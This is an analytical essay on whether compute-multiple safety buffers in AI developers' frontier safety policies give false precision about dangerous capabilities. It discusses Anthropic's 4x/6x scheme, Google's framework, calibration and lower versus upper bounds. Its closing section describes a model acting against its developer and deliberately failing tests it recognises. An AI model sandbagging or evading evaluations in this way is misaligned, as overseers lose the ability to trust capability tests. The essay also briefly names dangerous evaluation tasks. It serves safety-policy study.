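# Do compute-equivalent safety margins give false precision about dangerous AI capabilities?

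## What a compute-equivalent safety margin is

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for a small number of abilities that could help someone do great harm. A model might guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, break into computer networks unaided, or copy itself onto rented machines and keep running there. When a model falls short of the dangerous level, the company still has to judge how far short. Some developers and policy researchers have expressed that distance as a multiple of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This multiple is called a compute-equivalent safety margin. For example, a model has a sixfold margin if reaching the dangerous level would take about six times as much training compute. Critics doubt that the margin measures anything stable, while defenders think a rough number that outsiders can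 check is better than a judgment they can't.

### Why a test result needs a margin

AI models acquire dangerous abilities without anyone designing them in. A developer trains a model on a vast body of text, and the model picks up skill at chemistry or programming along with everything else, so the developer learns what it can do mostly by trying it out. Since 2023, companies have published policies that state what they will test for and what they will do about the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had one.

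These policies depend on a danger threshold, the level of a capability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards. The safeguards may be limits on who can use the model, or tighter security around its weights, the stored numbers a thief would need to run it. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set one threshold at a model that could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations, and another at a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat.

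A safety margin is the distance that a developer deliberately keeps between what tests show and the danger threshold. Developers need one because tests don't measure everything a model could ever do. A failed test shows only that these testers, with these tools, did not get the ability out of the model in the time they had. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) advises developers to treat any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound. In practice, the developer sets the test to raise the alarm at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one.

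A margin can cover improvements a model makes between tests, which developers run at intervals because testing takes time and staff. It can also cover post-training enhancements that someone finds after the test. These are anything that improves a model after its main training run, such as a web browser it can operate, a better way of wording requests, or software that lets several copies of the model divide up a task. If someone steals the weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model when a better technique appears.

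The margin's remaining purpose is to cover effort that was available at the time but that the testers left out. Drawing out a model's best performance, known as elicitation, costs money. Part of that cost is inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, which grows as the model reasons for longer or makes more attempts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that other actors may put "significantly more effort" into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the largest models, tells companies to consider the computing resources available at inference time. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code also tells them to quantify a safety margin that takes account of gaps in their own evaluations.

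### The units

Raw compute is a poor way to compare models trained several years apart, because training methods improve. Effective compute corrects for this by counting roughly how much compute a model would have needed without the improvements. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵. To make the comparison, a developer needs some measure of how good the model is. The usual candidate is test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training. Test loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so a developer can use a model's loss to work out how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it. In Google's 2024 framework, a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

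Compute-equivalent gain puts a price on an enhancement in the same currency. Davidson and colleagues define it in four steps.

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score on some benchmark.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute, and record the better score.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the better score without the enhancement.
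4. Divide C′ by C.

If an enhanced model scores as well on a benchmark as a plain one with five times the training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. This gain is specific to that benchmark. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator raises its arithmetic scores but does little for its translation.

The training–inference exchange rate is how much extra training compute gives the same improvement as a given increase in inference compute. Davidson and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, a 2022 system that solves programming problems by generating many candidate programs and choosing among them. A small version that generated a million candidates per problem beat a version that had about 100 times its training compute but generated only a thousand. A thousandfold increase in samples therefore helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. If each tenfold increase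 in samples has the same effect, each is equivalent to at least 4.6 times the training compute.

When several causes are at work, their factors multiply. Suppose the next model has 4 times the effective compute of the one that the developer tested, and someone then finds an enhancement with a gain of 2. The enhancement acts on the larger model, so the result performs like a model with 8 times the original compute. An adversary who spends enough on inference to gain another factor of 1.5 brings the total to 12. A margin that does all three jobs has to satisfy

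margin ≥ growth between tests × later enhancements × missing effort

Adding the three figures would give 7.5, well below their product. Multiplying them assumes that the size of each factor does not depend on the others, which is only roughly true. Asking a model to reason step by step helps large models more than small ones, which pushes the total above the product. But Davidson and colleagues suspect that several enhancements aimed at the same task overlap and together yield much less than the product of their separate gains, though they had too little data to be sure.

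### Anthropic's 4x interval and 6x buffer

The best-known margin of this kind comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. The danger threshold was the start of level 3. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself.

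Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run if necessary, and gave test loss as an example of how it would measure the increase. It also "aimed to set" a buffer of 6x, meaning that the tests should trigger when a model was still a factor of six below the threshold. The stated reason was that a company could pass the threshold before realizing it, because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests are slow. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while the tests ran.

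Let the effective compute at the danger threshold be 1. A 6x buffer puts the trigger at one sixth of that, or about 0.17. In the worst case, a test is run when the model is just below the trigger, so training continues until the next test, at four times that level, or about 0.67. That test shows that the model has passed the trigger, but the remaining margin is now 1 divided by 0.67, a factor of 1.5.

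A remaining margin of 1.5 is the worst case. A model that reached the trigger exactly when a test was due would still have the full factor of 6, and if the timing is random, the typical margin is about 3. But a company keeps a margin for the bad cases, and in the worst case 1.5 has to cover everything other than growth between tests. Part of it covers training that continues during the evaluation. If the computers run at a steady rate, going from 0.67 to 1 takes two thirds as long as going from 0.17 to 0.67, which is probably enough time for a test lasting a few weeks within a run of many months. That leaves very little for enhancements and shortfalls in elicitation. An enhancement worth 1.25 and an elicitation shortfall worth another 1.25 multiply to 1.56, which exceeds the margin.

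Google's 2024 framework left even less room. Google aimed to test its models at every 6x increase in effective compute, with warning tests that a model should pass before it came within 6x of the threshold. Growth of 6x between tests would therefore use up the entire compute part of the margin.

Besides the buffer, Anthropic had two other ways to account for enhancements. It would test every three months, regardless of any change in compute, to catch improvements in fine-tuning (extra training on a small, specialised body of data) and in tools. It also wrote some enhancements into the threshold itself. A model counted as level 3 if it could do the dangerous thing either immediately or with further post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Enhancements within that limit can have large effects. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning typically costs less than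 1% of training, and most of the compute-equivalent gains they surveyed were above 5. The clause therefore covers many enhancements, but only those that use techniques Anthropic knew about when it ran the test. Anything newer had to wait for the next quarterly round. This is reasonable for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, since at worst the tests are three months behind new techniques. If someone had stolen the weights, Anthropic could use a later test to learn how serious the theft was, but not to undo it.

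Of the buffer's jobs, the policy provided least for covering missing effort. Anthropic committed to testing with close to its best elicitation techniques because a thief might use good ones. It also wrote that if a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, the buffer should make withdrawing it unnecessary in most cases. The same factor of 1.5 would therefore have to serve a second purpose. Anthropic seems to have seen the difficulty, since it added that higher safety levels might require tests at every 2x, or a larger buffer to allow for the pace of new techniques. Testing at every 2x with the same 6x buffer would leave a factor of 3.

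Developers also have to translate a multiple of compute into a threshold on an actual test, and Anthropic's draft tests for autonomy linked the two only loosely. The company listed five placeholder tasks, each meant to take a human expert between two and eight hours. One was to write a simple program that spreads a language-model agent across undefended machines, and another was to plant a hidden behaviour in an open-source model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic described the 50% threshold as a conservative choice that implemented the safety buffer. It gave no calculation linking that threshold to a factor of six in compute, and with five tasks the threshold can only move in steps of a fifth.

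The same tests capped inference at roughly $1,000 per attempt, about what eight hours of an expert's time would cost. Anthropic said it would raise the cap to account for efficiency improvements it knew of but had not yet built. Someone with more at stake could spend more. At AlphaCode's exchange rate between inference and training compute, ten times the budget would be worth 4.6 times the training compute, about three times the factor of 1.5 that remains in the worst case. That rate comes from one system on programming problems and is not an estimate for autonomy tasks, but it shows how quickly spending alone could exhaust what remains.

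Anthropic has since withdrawn the 6x figure. Google still keeps a safety buffer, and its April 2026 framework describes the size of that buffer in words, with "alert thresholds" set "marginally earlier" than the danger thresholds.

### Two kinds of false precision

False precision means stating a quantity more exactly, or on a more definite scale, than the evidence supports. These two faults need different remedies.

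One form of false precision is stating a number more exactly than the evidence supports. If the evidence fits any margin between 3 and 12, a developer who reports a margin of six is being too precise, like someone who says a drive will take 43 minutes when it could take anywhere from half an hour to an hour. The developer can fix this by giving the range or saying "roughly six", and the number is still useful.

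The other fault is a scale that does not fit the thing measured. Some dangerous abilities may be threshold capabilities, which add little risk below some level and much risk above it. That level is different from the danger threshold, which is a line the developer draws in its own policy. Take a cyberattack in ten steps, all of which have to succeed. A model that completes only nine is of little use to an attacker who cannot do the remaining step himself, but a slightly better model gives him the whole attack. The count of nine steps out of ten doesn't show whether that better model is 1.1 times away in training compute or 20 times away.

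*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure used to calculate it. Test loss changes smoothly with compute but may be a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Tests of actual capabilities are more closely tied to risk, but their scores can jump without warning. A developer who calculates the multiple from test loss and applies it to a capability that jumps is treating two different measures as if they were the same. Replacing "six times" with "between three and twelve times" does not fix this, because the wider range is still a range of training compute.

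## The case for stating the margin as a number

Defenders of a compute-equivalent margin compare it with what a developer would otherwise publish, usually a phrase such as "sufficiently below" the threshold. They give several reasons for preferring the number, some of which hold even if it is inaccurate.

### Every decision to proceed implies a margin

A developer that continues training after its tests has implicitly judged how far its model is from the danger threshold. Suppose it plans a model with four times the effective compute of the one it tested, and won't test again until that model is finished. Going ahead makes sense only if the developer believes the threshold lies beyond that fourfold increase, or accepts the risk that it is nearer. If the developer states its margin, outsiders can tell which is true.

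*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. It argues that a developer that names no tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders then have trouble examining that tolerance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies on risk management. They scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

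Critics can reply that a decision reveals very little. In the example, the developer believes that the margin is above four, which is consistent with both 5 and 500, so the decision doesn't show that anyone at the company has a specific estimate, such as six, in mind. But a safety margin only has to be a lower bound, and "more than four" is a lower bound in units of compute that the developer relied on.

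Few developers publish even that much. SaferAI rated twelve developers on, among other things, whether they explain how post-training enhancements affect their assessment of a model. Seven scored 10% or less. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each, Anthropic for taking widely accessible enhancements into account and Microsoft for promising to retest at least every six months to see how far fine-tuning and tools have advanced. Commenting on a policy that scored 25%, Stelling and colleagues asked for more detail on what would make the safety buffer wide enough. Readers of such a policy know there is a buffer but can't tell whether it allows for a twofold or a hundredfold improvement.

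### Fixing the number before the results are in

A company usually decides whether a model is too close to the threshold after it has paid for the training, when a competitor may be about to release something better. If it has only promised to act when a model comes "close", it can decide then what "close" means. Choosing a number a year earlier leaves it less freedom to do so.

Critics of Anthropic's October 2024 policy rewrite objected largely that an opaque internal judgment had replaced a test result. Under the first version, a model reached the warning level for autonomy if it passed at least half of a set of tasks. The rewrite instead required a report arguing that the model was far enough from the threshold, and the chief executive and another senior officer made the final decision. Critics said that the person making the judgment had strong commercial reasons to release the model.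 They also complained that Anthropic had turned its old threshold for self-replication into a "checkpoint", which required more testing but no longer required stronger safeguards, without explaining why.

Part of the complaint went too far. The first policy had not fully specified its tests either, and it allowed Anthropic to conclude afterwards that a test had been too conservative. Anthropic also had a practical reason for wanting flexibility. In the policy's first year, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and replaced some placeholder tests with ones it considered more accurate, and both counted as departures from the policy. Still, the critics could point to "half of the tasks" and show what had been removed. It would have been harder to show that one vague phrase was weaker than another.

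Google's policy changed in a similar way. Version 2.0 of its framework described one danger threshold as substantially faster AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020–2024. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 dropped the figure and used "historical rates" as the comparison. They lowered Google's score for this and other losses of precision. They noted that a company may keep stricter rules internally than it publishes, and that outsiders cannot tell a sensible correction from a weakening unless the company explains the change.

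Stating the margin as a number also makes a safety policy easier to enforce. California's SB-53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A regulator can check whether a company tested at every fourfold increase in compute much more easily than whether it kept "an adequate buffer". But the fines also give companies a reason to leave numbers out, so such a law may produce vaguer policies unless it says what they must specify.

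The evidence suggests that when a company publishes its margin as a number, outsiders can see when the company changes it, and critics have something definite to ask about. It doesn't show that publishing a number keeps a company from abandoning it. Anthropic withdrew its 6x buffer, and nobody could stop it. Publishing the number helps only if weakening its own rules harms the company's reputation or has legal consequences.

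### Finding out that the number was wrong

A developer that states a sixfold margin has made a prediction. If it trains a model with three times the effective compute and that model crosses the threshold, the estimate was too high by at least a factor of two, and the developer can widen its next margin. If a model with ten times the compute still falls well short, the estimate was too low. A developer that described the same margin as "comfortable" learns much less from either result, because it never said how much it thought compute could grow before a model crossed the threshold.

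Outsiders can also find mistakes in a numerical margin without waiting for a new model. Anyone can divide Anthropic's published 6x buffer by its 4x testing interval and see that only a factor of 1.5 is left in the worst case. If the policy had promised "frequent" tests and a "substantial" buffer, nobody outside the company could have found this problem.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a worked case from a neighbouring problem. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to see whether it will do something harmful. Suppose testers try 520 prompts and get no harmful answer. They want to know whether the true rate of harmful answers is some feared rate p or a lower rate rp, where r is less than 1. To cut the odds in favour of the feared rate to a fraction τ of what they were, the testers need roughly

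n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

clean prompts. If the feared rate is one in a hundred and the alternative is half that, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds. If the feared rate is one in a thousand, it takes about 1,390, and the 520 prompts reduce the odds only to 0.77 of their earlier value. A developer can do this calculation before running the test, and so learn what a clean result will entitle it to claim. The formula assumes that the trials are roughly independent, and it deals with rates of harm, not with distances in compute. It supports the more general point that stated assumptions let people discover that a test is too small for the conclusion they want to draw from it.

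This kind of correction is slower for a compute-equivalent margin. A company trains few models large enough to test the prediction, and the most informative failure is the one it wanted to avoid. Heim and Koessler note that outsiders may need proprietary information about a company's training methods to verify a figure for effective compute, and that there is no standard way to calculate it. A company can therefore check its own margin long before a regulator can. Heim and Koessler consider the measure suitable for use inside companies but currently recommend against it for regulation.

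### One unit for several allowances

If a developer describes growth between tests, later enhancements and weak elicitation as "moderate", "modest" and "some", no one can tell whether a given buffer covers all three. Compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues call a "common currency", lets a developer compare enhancements with growth in training compute. The researchers place limited trust in each estimate, but argue that many noisy estimates together show the typical size of an enhancement's effect, which they put at one or two orders of magnitude of training compute.

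Their example of a safety buffer was to lower the pass mark on a test, not to set a multiple of compute. They suggested that research could inform the size of a buffer by measuring how fast the compute-equivalent gain of the best enhancements grows over time and finding out whether the total has a ceiling. They also said a developer might need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can block a risky enhancement.

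Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could build a compute buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" into legal thresholds, to allow for enhancements nobody has invented yet. These thresholds apply to any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. For example, if a regulator judged that models trained with 10²⁶ operations become worrying once people apply today's enhancements, a tenfold buffer would lower the threshold to 10²⁵. The proposal depends on their expectation that enhancements will remain limited and will not let a model skip several generations of growth in training compute. They don't derive the factor of ten. It lies in the middle of the range of 5 to 20 that they cite for enhancements that already existed, which is weak support for a buffer against future ones.

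A common unit also lets a developer convert a margin into time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes a little over 15 months and a tenfold increase about 20. Effective compute grows faster because methods also improve, so the real times are shorter. But a company that needs a year to build stronger security can still see that a sixfold margin leaves it little room for delay.

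Comparing developers has proved harder. The three leading companies all used effective compute to decide when to test in their first policies, which Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 and Google in May 2024. Google planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By the time SaferAI graded the twelve policies, only Anthropic's still combined a fixed period with a measure of compute growth, and it scored 100% on that criterion. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

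Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is a good one, so the 100% grade is no evidence that a fourfold interval is short enough. Naver's "sixfold" refers to performance, and there is no reason to think that a sixfold rise in performance matches a sixfold rise in effective compute, so two companies can publish the same multiple and mean different things by it. Heim and Koessler hope that effective compute could become something like GDP per capita, calculated for every model from an agreed basket of benchmarks. Until such an agreement exists, comparability is a better reason to standardise the number than to trust the numbers that companies have published.

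### How rough a multiple is

"Six times" can sound too exact partly because people read it on an ordinary scale, where six is clearly different from five and seven. People who work with compute use a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A buffer of "an order of magnitude", rounded to the nearest power of ten, could be anything from about 3 to about 30 times. If compute grows fourfold a year, an estimate that is off by a factor of two is off by six months. A developer that says "about six" means that the threshold is probably more than one large training run away but less than several.

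A margin calculated from several rough estimates can still be useful. Suppose it is the product of three estimates, each of which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all three are off by that much in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 (2 raised to the square root of 3). This cancellation fails when the errors share a cause. A team that is poor at elicitation will probably underestimate both what the model can do now and what the next enhancement would add, so its total error will be closer to a factor of eight.

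This argument answers the complaint that a margin of six is too exact, but not the complaint that training compute is the wrong scale.

### A range with its assumptions

In the most defensible version of the case, the developer publishes a range instead of a single figure, states its assumptions, and commits to act when the low end of the range gets too small. It never uses the high end to justify skipping a test or a safeguard.

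*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a sample of what the assumptions could look like in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The sample includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement from prompting and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work), and for additional training that uses over 10% of the original training compute. Anthropic's first policy had allowed for further training costing less than 1% of the original. A reader can disagree with either figure, or ask what happens after the year is over, without having to guess what the developer assumed.

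A developer could add a range to such a statement. It might estimate that a model is short of the danger threshold by a factor of 3 to 12 in compute, assuming a year of scaffolding improvements and a stated inference budget per attempt. It could then promise to start building the next level of safeguards once the low end of the range falls below its testing interval, a factor of 4. Here the low end is already below 4, so the work starts at once, even though the geometric middle of the range is 6. If the estimate is too pessimistic, the company has built its safeguards early. Heim and Koessler give legal compute thresholds a similar role, in which crossing one should trigger notification and closer testing, but the test results, not the compute figure, should normally decide which safeguards a company must keep.

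Even this version assumes, perhaps wrongly, that more compute brings a roughly predictable gain in the dangerous ability near the danger threshold. If a small increase in compute can take a model from failure to success at a point nobody can predict, no evidence supports the low end of the range.

Developers must also be able to convert new techniques and larger inference budgets into training compute for the dangerous task itself, not only for a convenient benchmark. The conversion can be rough, as long as the range is narrow enough to guide a decision, such as 3 to 12 rather than 1.1 to 1,000.

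The last premise is that people make better decisions with the range than they would with a careful judgment in words. If executives and regulators forget the assumptions and remember only "six times", publishing the number could leave them more confident than the evidence allows.

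## The case that the number misleads

Critics of compute-equivalent margins tend to combine three objections: the number is very uncertain, training compute is the wrong scale for dangerous abilities, and people act less carefully once they have a number to cite. Giving an honest range addresses the first objection but does little about the other two.

### What a range can and cannot fix

Developers often test for precursors, easier abilities that they expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways this can go wrong. The gap may be smaller than the developer thought, so that a model crosses the danger threshold before the next test. Or there may be no gap, because the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together,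 perhaps from a common cause.

A range helps when the gap is small, because the developer can plan for the low end. To allow for no gap at all, the range would have to start at 1. A margin of "between 1 and 12" means the model may already be at the threshold, so the developer would have to add safeguards whatever the test showed. If evidence shows that dangerous abilities often arrive without warning, better statistics about compute won't make the margin reliable.

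The evidence that people act worse once they have a number is thin, but an exchange from 2024 shows how it could happen. After testing its Claude 3 Opus model, Anthropic published informal estimates of what the model could do with three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining. Its teams gave the model a 30% chance of passing the warning test for autonomy, a 30% chance of passing at least one test for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance for cyberattacks. Together, these estimates put the chance of passing a test in at least one of the three areas between 30% and 65%, depending on how much the outcomes overlap.

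In the comments under *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a reader asked how high such an estimate would have to be before Anthropic acted as if a model had already triggered its warning tests. An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the estimates replied that it was reasonable to continue "basically regardless" of the probability, partly because the tests already had a 6x buffer in effective compute. Later that year, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. The employee may therefore have been relying partly on a margin that Anthropic had not built into all its tests.

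The employee had other reasons. A model that passed a warning test would trigger a pause anyway, and Anthropic would probably rerun the tests early if it found a promising new technique. The employee also warned that readers were trusting the 30% figure too much, and that tying a pause to it would risk "epistemic distortions", presumably because forecasters would have a reason to bias their forecasts.

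The contributors may also have forecast different events. This employee was thinking of the warning tests Anthropic would use in the next round, while others may have meant the current ones. Readers could not have learned this from a published estimate of "20% to 40%". But one comment thread can't establish that people generally make worse decisions when given numbers, and a phrase such as "a comfortable buffer" might have reassured the employee just as much.

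### The calibration problem

A developer might want a test that triggers when a model reaches one sixth of the effective compute at the danger threshold.

1. Describe the dangerous ability.
2. Find T, the effective compute at which a model first has that ability.
3. Divide T by 6.
4. Find out how a model with T/6 scores on the test, and make that score the pass mark.

Nobody can carry out step 2 in advance. Until a model crosses the threshold, the developer knows only that T is larger than the compute of its best model, and even that may be wrong if the testers missed something.

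Any error in T goes straight into the margin, because

actual margin = T ÷ compute at which the test goes off

Say a developer's best model has 1 unit of effective compute, and the developer guesses that T, the compute at the threshold, is 12 and sets the test to go off at 2. If the guess is right, the margin is 6. If T is really 4, the margin is only 2, which is less than a fourfold testing interval. A model tested just below 2 units could then grow to almost 8, twice T, before the next test. If T is really 60, the margin is 30, and at fourfold growth a year the test goes off more than a year before it needs to. A developer that calls its buffer "6x" is therefore claiming to know T.

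Anthropic's first policy let staff replace a test they judged too conservative, which it defined as having a buffer greater than 6x. But nobody can establish that a buffer is greater than 6x without knowing T, which is unknown.

A test that was too lenient would give no warning. Anthropic would learn that its buffer was too small when staff discovered that a model had already passed the threshold during training, which the buffer was meant to prevent. Staff were then to lock down the weights at once, executives would decide whether to delete them, and the company would revise its policy, for instance by testing more often.

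A defender can reply that developers should calibrate on harmless abilities. Models acquired many of these some time ago, such as adding a working feature to an unfamiliar program. For each one, the developer has models with and without the ability, so it can find T. It can then check how a model with one sixth of that compute scored on easier tasks of the same kind.

After doing this for dozens of abilities, the developer might find that models at T/6 passed between 30% and 60% of the easier tasks. A pass mark of 30% would be a cautious choice for the dangerous ability. When a model acquires that ability, the developer can check how much warning the test gave and adjust the next test. Earlier generations of models can provide the same kind of record.

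This reply is good because it replaces a guess with an estimate that has a track record. But it assumes that the dangerous ability grows with compute in much the same way as the harmless ones. That may be false if the dangerous ability depends on a long chain of steps or on practical laboratory skill, while the harmless tasks are short and easy to grade.

The easier tasks also have to resemble what an attacker would do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from the set. They also doubt that the easier abilities will reliably come first. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from material in its prompt. A better elicitation method could improve the easier and the dangerous abilities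 at once, so a gap measured with older methods might disappear.

Checking afterwards is also difficult, because someone has to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and a careful company will add safeguards before it is sure the model has.

### Anthropic withdraws the buffer

In May 2024, five months before it dropped the buffer, Anthropic explained in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* that it had specified alarming test results in advance so that commercial pressure would not erode its standards. It accepted that this might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". It also expected that very specific requirements would not last where research questions were still open.

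Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, dropped the 6x buffer and the earlier plan to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. Instead, testers had to show that realistic attackers could not get dangerous results from the model, and informally forecast how far scores would rise before the next full round of tests. The findings and forecasts went into the report on which the chief executive and another senior officer based their decision. Anthropic still required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but lengthened the time-based trigger from three months to six.

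Anthropic gave its official reasons for changing its testing requirements in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It wrote that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough" to predict confidently the precise buffer it needed, though it hoped to do so one day. It had also found that specific testing methods could go out of date as research advanced. Testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and over improving their methods.

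A review of the policy's first year gives these reasons some support. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, it still did not know how to design its tests around the 6x buffer a year after choosing that figure. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and "rough predictions". This is better evidence than a general remark about immature science, because the company was admitting that it had fallen short of its own policy.

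The crowding-out explanation is harder to assess. The missing techniques are consistent with a hurried team, but asking a model to reason step by step takes little effort, and a team that forgets to do it in a three-month cycle could also forget in a six-month one. Anthropic could also have hired more testers, or run a light check every three months and a thorough one every six.

The change also gave the company more freedom. It no longer had to stop at any score set in advance, and it could wait up to twice as long between checks on new enhancements. A company that only wanted fewer constraints could have given the same reasons for the change.

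However, the new policy was stricter in one respect. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic promised to act as though the model had crossed it. This rule does not need a value for T, and a judgment in words gave useful warning in at least one case. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 under its existing safeguards, it noted that the model had improved on stand-in tasks for making biological weapons and that later models would soon be near or past the threshold. The company then decided to bring in the stronger safeguards. But the rule also makes calibration harder, because a company that adds safeguards while still unsure may never find out where the threshold was.

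The withdrawal supports the complaint about uncertainty, since Anthropic said it had difficulty confidently predicting a precise buffer. Publishing a range would have solved this problem, but the company did not offer one. In explaining the withdrawal, Anthropic did not say whether having a number had led staff to make worse decisions.

The evidence on the complaint about scale is mixed. Anthropic kept using effective compute to decide when to test. Its first policy had suggested measuring effective compute by test loss, but it later planned to use performance on datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It described how to measure effective compute as an open research question. It also had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and better prompting, so it counted them in calendar months. A safety margin has to cover those gains, and at least in 2024, Anthropic could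 not express them in units of compute.

Anthropic still used multiples of effective compute in 2026 to illustrate a danger threshold for automated AI research. If a normal year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency, that is 9x progress, and twice that pace would be about 81x in a year. These multiples measure speed, which a company can compare with earlier years, whereas a safety margin measures the distance to a point that nobody has located. Even so, Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July 2026, and conceded that it had been hard to put into practice.

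In October 2024, Anthropic also explained why it thought it could manage without a numerical buffer for now. It saw minimal risk in rough predictions while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. If abilities stop improving smoothly, however, the company will need those predictions more, and they will be harder to make. Judgment has also become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling the threshold out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

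Barnett and Thiergart argue that the 2024 policy still depended on a buffer, as any decision to proceed does, but didn't specify one. By removing the figure, Anthropic only stopped claiming to know the buffer's size.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

To rule out danger, a developer needs an upper bound on a model's ability, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can only supply lower bounds. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but when the model fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of it. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could yet truly put an upper bound on what such models can do.

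The paper's main example comes from tests that were already public in 2024. The CyberSecEval 2 benchmark measured whether models could exploit buffer overflows, programming errors that let attackers write to memory they shouldn't be able to access. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Its single-attempt success rate rose about fourteenfold without any additional training compute.

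A margin is an attempt to get from the lower bound to an upper one. If testing shows an ability equivalent to L units of effective compute, a developer that relies on a margin of m is claiming that

true ability ≤ m × L

The test provides L but not m. The developer has to base m on how much more people later got out of models that had seemed to fail. Those cases show how large the shortfall usually is, and perhaps the largest it has been so far, but not how large it could be. A developer who had seen only cases from before Naptime might have chosen a much smaller m than one who had also seen that result.

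A larger margin is still not an upper bound, and it makes the alarm less informative. If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold margin covers more than three years of growth. Several generations of models nowhere near the threshold would set off the alarm, and the developer would learn little about which of them needed stronger safeguards.

An upper bound also has no clear meaning until someone specifies how hard an attacker may try. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* acknowledges that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to draw an ability out of a model and training the model to have it. With enough money and data, an attacker could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. It is more useful to ask what a particular kind of attacker could achieve with the resources they are likely to have.

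Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could, in principle, answer this question for human misuse if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task, but these last only while attackers can't get the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, and that the tests of 2024 did not meet the standard.

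For amateurs, then, a margin can do much of what its defenders want. If skilled testers with ten times an amateur's budget fail to get a dangerous result, that is real evidence, though not proof, that amateurs would fail too, and the margin mainly has to cover techniques not yet invented. The strength of a failed test depends on how hard and how well the testers tried, so Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they treat failed tests as weak evidence in general. The Naptime result shows that the earlier testers had left a great deal undone, but it doesn't show that a thorough search would have been equally uninformative.

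Their argument is much stronger for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found, so the testers' advantage over human attackers would no longer help. It might also recognise a test and fail it deliberately. L would then reflect only what the model had shown the testers, and multiplying it by six, or by a hundred, would not give the developer an upper bound on what the model could do.

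## Allowances that use no compute figure

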